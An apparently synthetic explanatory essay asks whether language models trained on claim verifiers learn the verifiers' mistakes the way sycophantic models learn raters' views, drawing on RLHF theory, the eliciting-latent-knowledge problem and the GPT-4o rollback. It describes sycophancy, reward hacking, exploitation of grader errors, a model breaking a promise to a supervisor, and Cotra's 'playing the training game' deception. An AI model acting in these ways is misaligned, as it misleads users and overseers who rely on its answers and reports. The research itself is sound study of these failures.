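# Conformity to automated graders as a form of sycophancy

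## Sycophancy, claim verifiers and what it means to conform to a grader

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with people even when the facts don't support them. For example, a model may go along with a falsehood that a user states confidently, or review a poem more favorably when the user mentions that he wrote it. The common explanation is that companies train chat assistants on human ratings, and because people somewhat prefer answers that match their own views, the models learn to give such answers.

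Developers now train models on ratings from automatic graders as well as from people. For factual writing, the grader may be a claim verifier, a program that splits an answer into separate factual claims, checks each one, usually against documents it retrieves, and rewards the model for those it accepts. Verifiers make mistakes, and a model trained with one could learn the mistakes along with the facts. That looks like sycophancy toward a program instead of a person, though the resemblance may be superficial.

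### Which agreement counts

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses "sycophancy" to describe a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test, an assistant could name John Donne as the author of his "Song" when asked directly, but attributed the poem to Sylvia Plath after the user did.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their scoring method therefore starts by giving each claim one of seven labels (valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, unverifiable). A language model then classifies the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.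 Agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun is not flagged, but strongly disputing it is the opposite error, which they call inappropriate pushback. A hedged response can also be a form of agreement. If a user asks by what mechanism vaccines cause autism, a model that replies that the picture is "complex and still debated" concedes the false premise without stating it.

There are good reasons not to count agreement with valid claims as sycophancy. When the user's opinion matches the evidence, a truthful model and a flattering one give the same answer, so an observer cannot tell which is which. A score based on raw agreement would also favour a model that contradicts everybody. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary using three conditions: a cue from the user, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of what the paper calls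 epistemic integrity, such as weaker factual grounding or a missing correction. Neither warmth nor a change of mind in response to new evidence meets the last condition.

A model may also endorse a user's false claim because it would have given the same wrong answer unprompted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method still flags that response. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reserve the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where the false claim changes the model's answer. Their main tests keep only questions that a model answers correctly on its own, then count how often it changes its answer when a false claim is added. This stricter definition is more useful for verifiers, because a model that already had a fact wrong before training has not conformed to a verifier that makes the same mistake.

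### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices into a training signal. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual sequence:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy as a reference.
2. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The gap between two scores predicts the choice: under the standard formula, a gap of one point means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.
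3. The model in training, called the policy, writes new responses and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy toward higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting far from the frozen copy.

In the last step of RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model's prediction of what annotators would choose, so even training on human feedback uses an automated grader. If annotators tend to prefer responses that echo the opinion in the prompt, the reward model can learn to treat that agreement as a sign of quality, and the policy can then earn reward by agreeing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy among the things RLHF can amplify, along with labeler biases, reward model errors and a preference for verbosity.

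### Training on a claim verifier

A claim verifier replaces the overall preference with a series of small factual judgments. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a typical version:

1. The policy writes a long answer, and a language model breaks it into atomic claims.
2. A search engine returns documents that bear on the claims.
3. A language model compares each claim with the documents and accepts or rejects it.
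4. A formula turns the verdicts into one number, the reward.

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract claims and judge them, and Google Search to find the evidence. Running these operations in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made the verifier fast enough to score answers during training.

Designs differ in the last step. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two rewards, one equal to the share of supported claims and a binary one that depends on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the claims with a reward model for truthfulness instead of using online retrieval, so the verdicts depend on that model's weights.

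The reward changes the policy through an update rule, often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Chen and colleagues omit this step. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single step can change the policy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that GRPO doesn't need the value network used in an earlier method, because it compares each answer with its group. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, points out that GRPO amplifies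 whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### A true claim that costs reward

In an invented example, a user asks about a lighthouse that was finished in 1872, stands 31 metres tall and received electric light in 1954. The policy gives all three facts correctly. The verifier's search returns a reliable page with the year of construction and the height, and an old guidebook that wrongly dates the electric light to 1961. The verifier accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, even though it is true.

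Chen and colleagues' precision measure divides the number of accepted claims by the total plus one, so the correct answer scores 2/4, or 0.50. With an accurate verifier, it would have scored 3/4. Suppose the same GRPO group contains two more answers, one that leaves out the electric light and one that dates it to 1961.

| Year given for the electric light | Claims accepted | Reward | Reward minus group average |
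|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 (true) | 2 of 3 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| none | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| 1961 (false) | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | +0.11 |

The update pushes the policy away from the true answer, slightly toward saying nothing and more strongly toward repeating the guidebook's error. Chen and colleagues add a bonus for detail, but it would not help the true answer because it counts only accepted claims. They also add a bonus for answers that a language model prefers to a reference answer, which could help or hurt the true answer. Under the binary design, the true answer also scores worse because it contradicts a retrieved document.

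A verifier can reject a true claim even when no document is misleading. In an experiment in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of learning from streamed claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about half of the true claims, and these were almost exactly the ones that had no source.

### Whose beliefs they are

A user's opinion is part of the prompt, so the policy can condition on it directly, and it varies between conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants' feedback on the same argument shifted depending on whether the user said they liked or disliked it. A fixed set of opinions would not produce this shift, so the model needs something closer to a rule, such as moving toward whatever the user has said.

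An annotator's views reach the policy more slowly, through many comparisons that the reward model condenses into a score. The annotator and the user are often the same person or play the same role. Voters on the website Chatbot Arena compare responses as users, and the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose responses as though they had written the requests themselves. The belief that shapes the rating may then be visible in the prompt, so the policy can learn a rule about users from the ratings. When annotators share a view that no prompt mentions, the policy can learn it only from the pattern of rewards.

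A claim verifier's "belief" is shorthand for the verdict it would return on a claim. That verdict depends on the language model's weights, its instructions and the documents its search finds. These stay mostly fixed during a training run, and the policy has no access to them. The lighthouse question contains no hint of the year 1961, so the policy can't learn that this year earns a reward until it produces it and receives one.

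Li and colleagues define sycophancy as requiring a cue from a user. A verifier provides no such cue, so conformity to a verifier isn't sycophancy by their definition. Anyone who extends the term to cover it has to argue that a hidden pattern of rewards has the same effect as an openly stated opinion.

### Three senses of conforming to the grader

"Conforming to the grader" can mean at least three things, all different from the most familiar kind of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, and with verifiers it often involves changing the length or format of answers. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding precision alone produced short answers, because one correct fact scores as well as fifty. When they also rewarded detail, an early model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and then listing many correct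 facts about immigration law. These tricks exploit what the reward formula leaves out, so they would work just as well against a verifier that never made a factual mistake.

Inherited conformity depends on the grader making mistakes in training. The policy reproduces the grader's pattern of verdicts on new questions and doesn't need to represent the grader to do so. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer short questions or say "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions it had never trained on, the model declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had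 known. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. The judge scored whole short answers from its own knowledge, so the result applies to claim verifiers only by analogy. It also suggests a limit to the lighthouse case, because wrong verdicts on single answers mostly affected only those questions, while doubts about a whole kind of question spread. A habit of answering at a certain length also spread in these runs, but it isn't specific to former states and would remain if those eleven verdicts were corrected.

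Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model need not put this reasoning into words. They took a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, in a coding task they could finish only by using it. The copy whose documents said the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. A model can drift toward short answers without any beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues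 exclude from their definition an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit targets for points, because it had no notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model might also shorten its answers because it believed the grader liked them short, so the two categories can overlap.

In-context deference occurs when a model changes its answer because a source in the prompt holds a different view. Shapira and colleagues added a false claim to multiple-choice questions and varied only who made it. Four frontier models followed the claim both when it came from the user and when it came from a neutral third party, and they followed credible-looking sources far more often than the user. Unlike a habit of writing long answers, this shift depends on what the prompt asserts and who is said to assert it. A verifier could cause it only if the policy saw its verdict, for instance as tool output,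 but in the training described above the verdict arrives as a reward after the answer is complete.

### One cause, and the same remedies?

Sycophancy toward people and conformity to verifiers share a cause in a weak sense, because both kinds of training reward what the evaluator accepts, whether or not it is true. The stronger claim is that the policy learns the same thing from both, such as a general disposition to infer what its evaluator believes and say it. Inherited conformity alone gives little support for that claim, because a model can pick up a grader's doubt about former states without any such disposition.

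The practical question is whether remedies for sycophancy toward people also work on models trained with verifiers. An instruction to disregard the user's opinion targets something in the prompt, but a verifier's blind spot doesn't appear there. Correcting the verdicts used in training could in principle help in both cases. But even if the two problems share a cause, the same remedy might not work on both, and a remedy that did might work for unrelated reasons. Whether they share a cause and whether they share a remedy therefore need separate evidence.

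## The theoretical argument that reward favours whatever the evaluator believes

In the lighthouse example, one update pushed the policy toward the year that the verifier accepted. A standard formula gives the policy that such updates would produce if training ran to completion. The formula includes the evaluator's score but has no term for whether the answer is true, and most of the theoretical case for a shared cause starts from this omission.

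### Where training settles

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual training objective as the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen reference copy. If the policy could take on any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

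π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training.
- r(x,y) is the evaluator's score for the answer.
- β sets the price of drifting from the reference model. A small β lets the score dominate.
- exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

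Suppose the reference model gives the true answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular false answer 40% of the time. The evaluator scores the true answer 0.2 and the false one 0.8, and β is 0.2. The true answer's weight is 0.6 × exp(1), or about 1.63, and the false answer's is 0.4 × exp(4), or about 21.84. Dividing by the total gives the true answer a probability of about 7%. If the two scores were swapped, its probability would be about 97%.

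The arithmetic is the same whether the scores come from an annotator with a misconception or from a verifier that found a bad web page. Wang and colleagues make this point in general terms, treating human ratings, AI judges and programmatic checkers as versions of one imperfect evaluator. They expect policies to pander to AI judges as well as to people.

How far the true answer falls depends on β and on how sure the model was to begin with. With the same scores of 0.2 and 0.8, its share after training would be:

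| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 31% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 83% | 73% | 31% | 2% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 83% | 20% |

A model that is nearly certain of a fact mostly keeps stating it unless the penalty is weak. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer that the reference model can produce. Actual training only approximates this, because a neural network cannot adjust its answers to each prompt separately and training often stops before it converges.

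### The amplification theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same optimum and ask when it is more sycophantic than the reference model. They take prompts that convey a false belief and mark each possible response with a 1 if it endorses the belief and a 0 if it doesn't. Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β used here. In the present notation, training changes the rate of endorsement on a prompt by

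p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference model's responses that endorse the belief, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, m₀ is the same average over the other responses, and Z is the average over all responses. If the false answer in the worked example echoes the user, the formula gives a rise of 53 percentage points, from 40% to 93%.

This is a special case of a result about any measurable feature of a response. Training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature covaries positively with exp(r/β) among the reference model's responses, meaning that responses with the feature have a higher exp(r/β) on average.

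Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, provided the reference model sometimes endorses the belief and sometimes doesn't. A higher average reward for endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the exponential gives the best-scoring responses extra weight. Average rewards determine the direction only when the optimisation is weak. In a hypothetical case, every correcting response scores 0.3, while 95% of endorsing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 1, so the average reward for endorsement is only 0.05. With β at 1, m₁ is 1.09 and m₀ is 1.35, so training reduces endorsement. With β at 0.2, m₁ is 8.4 and m₀ is 4.5, so training increases it.

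The rest of the theory traces the reward to the annotators' choices. The reward model is trained on these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula that converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference. Only comparisons between an endorsing response and a correcting one can make the reward favour endorsement. If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing responses earn a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsing response, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

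It isn't enough for annotators to prefer endorsement in most pairs. If they favour it by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten and reject it by 99% to 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative. If their choices don't fit the model, the average has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge that real training, which has none of these, could alter the predicted effects. They tested the direction of the effect with a simpler method, which draws several responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. Drawing more responses made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where public reward models gave endorsing responses the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the other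 prompts. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but did not train a model with it.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain sycophancy differently in *Epistemic Traps*. They model the policy as an agent that has too simple a view of its feedback and treats approval as accuracy. This view leads the agent to flatter, and the flattery can sustain itself because the feedback it receives fits the view. A policy that treated "accepted by the verifier" as "true" could get stuck in the same way. However, this account assumes that a language model holds beliefs about its feedback and acts on them, an assumption the covariance result doesn't need.

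### Putting the verifier's verdict in place of the user's belief

One can try applying the theorem to verifiers by defining a feature that equals 1 when a response asserts what the verifier would accept, and considering only questions on which the verifier is wrong. The covariance result holds for any feature, so this step of the argument also holds for verifiers.

With human ratings, endorsement earns more on some prompts and less on others. The condition is easier to meet if the reward is simply the verdict, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, because every accepted answer outscores every rejected one and m₁ exceeds m₀ by construction. A more complicated reward could break this link, for instance if the preference bonus in Chen and colleagues' reward outweighed a wrong verdict.

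The part about annotators and Bradley–Terry doesn't apply to a claim verifier, which doesn't usually learn its verdicts from comparisons. The argument needs an account of the verifier's errors instead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia regard a tilted reward from something like a proof checker as a failure of specification, and they see their analysis as support for feedback from rules and models, which could avoid the annotators' biases. Replacing the annotators would remove any preference they have for agreement with the user, but the covariance result would still apply to the replacement's mistakes.

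The factor p(1 − p) also matters more when the belief is missing from the prompt. When a user states a falsehood, the model may well become more likely to repeat it, and training can then reinforce the repetition. But if the reference model dates the lighthouse's electric light to 1961 only once in 10,000 answers, a group of eight answers will almost never contain that year for GRPO to reinforce. Even the ideal optimum, with the scores and β of the worked example, would raise that year's share only to about 0.2%. Training should therefore teach the policy a verifier's false beliefs mainly where the reference model is already unsure or sometimes makes the same mistake. Such cases may not be rare, because the policy and the verifier's language model have often learned from similar text.

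The argument is weakest in moving from trained prompts to new ones. The formula gives a separate optimum for each training prompt and implies nothing about other prompts, so a network needs some rule to generalise. For sycophancy, the short rule of endorsing the user's opinion can increase reward on any topic, and even on both sides of the same dispute. No equally short rule covers a verifier's mistakes. The policy has to predict the verdict from something it can detect, such as the kind of question, the obscurity of the fact or the style of the answer. The former states in Yue and Vance's experiment offered such a pattern, but one bad guidebook does not.

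How closely a claim verifier resembles a human annotator depends on why annotators reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that annotators may like responses that feel supportive of the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. A claim verifier has no obvious counterpart to this preference. They also suggest that annotators may favour responses that match their own beliefs, which the user sometimes shares, and they conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses. In that case the annotator's belief drives the reward, and the user's words matter only because they hint at that belief. A verifier's false belief drives the reward in the same way, but the user's words don't hint at what it is.

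### Random errors and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier's mistakes with two rates. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the policy can learn to prefer correct answers only from J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In one of the surveyed studies, a language model that checked answers to maths problems had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so J was about 0.5.

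Suppose first that the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is correct. The policy then learns more slowly if J is positive but below 1, and learns nothing if J is zero. A negative J trains the policy toward wrong answers. In the long run, at the KL-regularised optimum, the odds of a correct answer are the starting odds times exp(J/β). With β at 0.2 and a starting share of 60%, a perfect verifier raises the share of correct answers to 99.6%, and a verifier with a J of 0.5 raises it to 95%. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy, but they don't push the policy toward wrong answers as long as J is positive.

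A policy can't learn random errors because nothing predicts them. A wrong answer may earn a reward by luck, but the next answer like it probably won't, and over many samples the luck averages out. A systematic error depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Answers with that property earn more on average, so the update reinforces it. The survey calls such a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the property often enough for this to happen. False negatives can also shape behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, policies learned to answer in Chinese.

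A single value of J can hide a systematic error. If a verifier judges 95% of questions perfectly and reverses every verdict on the remaining 5%, all on one subject, its overall J is about 0.9, but its J on that subject is −1. The worked example is a milder case. If 0.2 and 0.8 are the rates at which the verifier accepts the true and the false answer, J for that question is −0.6, and the true answer's odds shrink by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

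Many of a claim verifier's errors are likely to be of this local kind, because they depend on the question and on the documents that exist about it. The policy doesn't control which questions it gets, so it can't steer towards a blind spot as it can adopt a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* finds that errors the policy can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or stay contained. In one study, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths test, against 76% with clean rewards. Not every model is this tolerant, as Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. A policy can also learn to say less about a subject without controlling its questions, as Yue and Vance's model did. Controlled experiments are needed to determine which errors spread to new questions, because the formula can't settle this.

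The two rates also change with the model under test. The survey cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model writing them was stronger. A J measured before training may therefore be too high for the later stages.

### Where the evaluator is right, honesty and conformity look the same

The argument so far concerns questions the evaluator gets wrong. When the evaluator is right, an honest model and a conforming one give the same answers, just as they do when a user is right. The identification problem is that both models then earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

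*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the argument through a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a plan. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening in the vault. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence.

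The training could produce a "direct translator", which translates what the predictor has computed into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ when a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's is that it is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

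If every training label is correct, the two reporters have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces them. The 60/40 example works the same way, with reward in place of loss.

Better labels don't remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from a person who planned the deception and so knows more than an observer, and then from people who use AI assistants to understand more. Such labels would expose the original simulator. But a new simulator that reasons as well as the better-informed labeller would match the new labels, and it would still fail on events that the labeller can't understand. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so their argument shows that these methods don't guarantee honesty, but not that models usually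 become simulators.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the thought experiment into theorems and drop the assumption that the evaluator is human. An agent is honest, on their definition, if it gives the answer that it considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the evaluator's best guess instead. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn how those mistakes arise, then every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest possible reward however circumstances change.
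- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator.

The impossibility in the title means that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorems don't establish how often training would produce a dishonest one. No existing model earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances, so an actual policy might learn some of a verifier's predictable mistakes and miss others. Simulating a claim verifier in full would also be hard, because the policy would need to predict what the search returns and how another language model reads it. A crude substitute, such as repeating what most web pages assert, would be much easier to learn, and simply reporting what the policy knows might be too.

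Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argues that a sufficiently capable model would knowingly conform to its evaluators' beliefs. Her hypothetical model, Alex, understands that people are training it and how they rate its behaviour. When the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows better, repeating their belief gets more reward than honesty does. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would probably get more reward by lying about the discovery. She calls the general strategy "playing the training game". Honesty can get as much reward as this strategy only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would get more, and even then training would not favour honesty. More careful evaluators would leave fewer such situations, but Alex would still get more reward by exploiting their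 remaining mistakes.

Some people have objected to Cotra that honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy, so training might settle on it even if it gets slightly less reward. She finds the arguments she has heard unconvincing and thinks relying on them is dangerous. The objection is stronger when a verifier is rarely wrong, because playing the training game then adds little reward and a policy has few chances to discover it.

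Cotra's scenario requires a model that understands its own training, which makes it a form of reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense. A human simulator has to model how the evaluator reasons, but it doesn't need to know that the evaluator controls its reward. Inherited conformity requires neither an understanding of training nor a model of the evaluator. All three would produce the same wrong answer about the lighthouse, so the answer alone is poor evidence for any one of them.

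A model that conforms may not be lying, either. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. If training rewards both honesty and a falsehood, a system can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A policy that dates the lighthouse's electric light to 1961 may still store the correct year or may have lost it. The verifier gives the same reward in both cases, but a test that compares the policy's statements with its internal beliefs would find a mismatch only in the first. In Yue and Vance's runs, knowledge of the capitals mostly survived.

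### Do documents anchor a verifier to the world?

A defender of claim verifiers could object that this argument treats a verdict as an opinion. An annotator may reward an answer because it is pleasant to read, but a verifier has to find evidence. Its verdicts depend on documents that exist whether or not anyone likes their contents, and most claims in reliable documents are true.

The objection is partly right. A verifier that receives only claims and documents gives the same verdict whichever side the user is on, so the policy gains no reward by changing its answer from one user to the next. This removes the incentive most characteristic of sycophancy. If the evidence is good, J is also high on most questions, and the true answer usually earns the most reward. When the verifier makes a mistake, developers can often trace it to a document and correct it, which is harder with a preference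 for agreement.

A document can be wrong about the fact it reports. In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the reward can depend only on what the evaluator observes, so a fact affects the reward only through the evidence the evaluator sees. One of their examples is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge is jammed and always shows no wind. If developers check the answers against the same reports, the model is rewarded for repeating "no wind". If they check against another station, it gets more reward by estimating the wind from the remaining measurements. A second source helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's.

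The vault's camera shows the world more directly than any web page does, but Christiano and colleagues still don't want to rely on adding more cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. That danger is smaller for a policy that only answers questions, because it can't tamper with the web pages its verifier reads. Even without tampering, though, the pages can be wrong or missing.

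Human and automated evaluators also differ less than they seem to. A rater who looks up each claim relies on the same documents as the verifier, and the verifier's language model interprets those documents with its own biases. The more important difference is whether an evaluator checks claims or rewards the answers it prefers, and both humans and programs can do either.

Documents therefore reduce, perhaps greatly, the number of questions on which a true answer earns less reward than a false one. On the questions that remain, the false answer still maximises reward. Documents may even make the remaining errors easier to learn. Different raters have different misconceptions, and the ones they don't share partly cancel out when developers pool their ratings, whereas a verifier that always retrieves the same faulty guidebook repeats the same mistake consistently. Adding more automatic judges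 may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

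## Evidence from human ratings and from models trained on them

The theory does not settle how strongly raters prefer agreement, or how much of the sycophancy in existing models comes from that preference. The comparison with claim verifiers depends on both, because conformity to a verifier can have the same cause as sycophancy only if evaluators cause sycophancy.

### The original case against human ratings

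Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that assistants are sycophantic, that raters reward sycophancy, and that optimising for raters' preferences can increase it. Their evidence is strong for the first claim and weaker for the other two.

Sharma et al. (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for feedback on arguments, attributed poems to the wrong poets, and challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After this challenge, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the tests could not isolate its effect by comparing them with a model trained without it.

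Sharma and colleagues studied what raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression predicted the rater's choice from the labels. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

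They also wrote or collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because a bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the sycophantic answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

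Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction to the false answer, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to hear their own stated opinion repeated can't explain their errors. Either they already shared the misconception or the false answer convinced them. A claim verifier could fail in either way.

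Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 responses from a model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the selected responses repeated users' wrong answers and misattributions less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to give biased feedback and repeat users' misattributions more often. It was already sycophantic when that training began, so they suspect that earlier stages of training also contribute. In their abstract, they call sycophancy "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

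### What raters prefer when agreement is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the validity labels described earlier to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, which Sharma and colleagues' regression did not do. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and graded every interaction that contained a claim, which left 41,783 instances. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time.

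Their measure is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was preferred. The differences below are in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
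| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, from 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. In the remaining comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

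These figures weaken the simple account that raters like agreement and models learn to provide it. If this account were right, raters would broadly prefer agreement, even when the user is wrong. But the gaps between preferred and rejected responses are often largest when the user's claim is valid, and in those cases rewarding agreement also rewards accuracy. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, and in Community Alignment they were barely more likely to.

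But Chatbot Arena is a large exception. Its voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. This fits the conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as these voters do. The datasets also differ in other ways, including their instructions and the models compared, so this is only suggestive.

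A reward model could also learn to favor agreement even when the human preferences it is trained on are correct. If most claims in a dataset are valid, agreement predicts the ratings well, and the reward model may then favor agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, because their training runs used automated judges rather than these ratings.

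A weak preference can still have a strong effect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If two responses differ only in how agreeable they are, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the more agreeable one by 1.4 when β is 1 and by about 37 when β is 0.1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't highlight results for false factual claims, which would be the most useful for a comparison with claim verifiers. Their strongest evidence that raters reward unwarranted agreement concerns moral and personal matters, which claim verifiers mostly don't judge.

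### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, suggests that changing the reward can make a deployed assistant noticeably more sycophantic. The company began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

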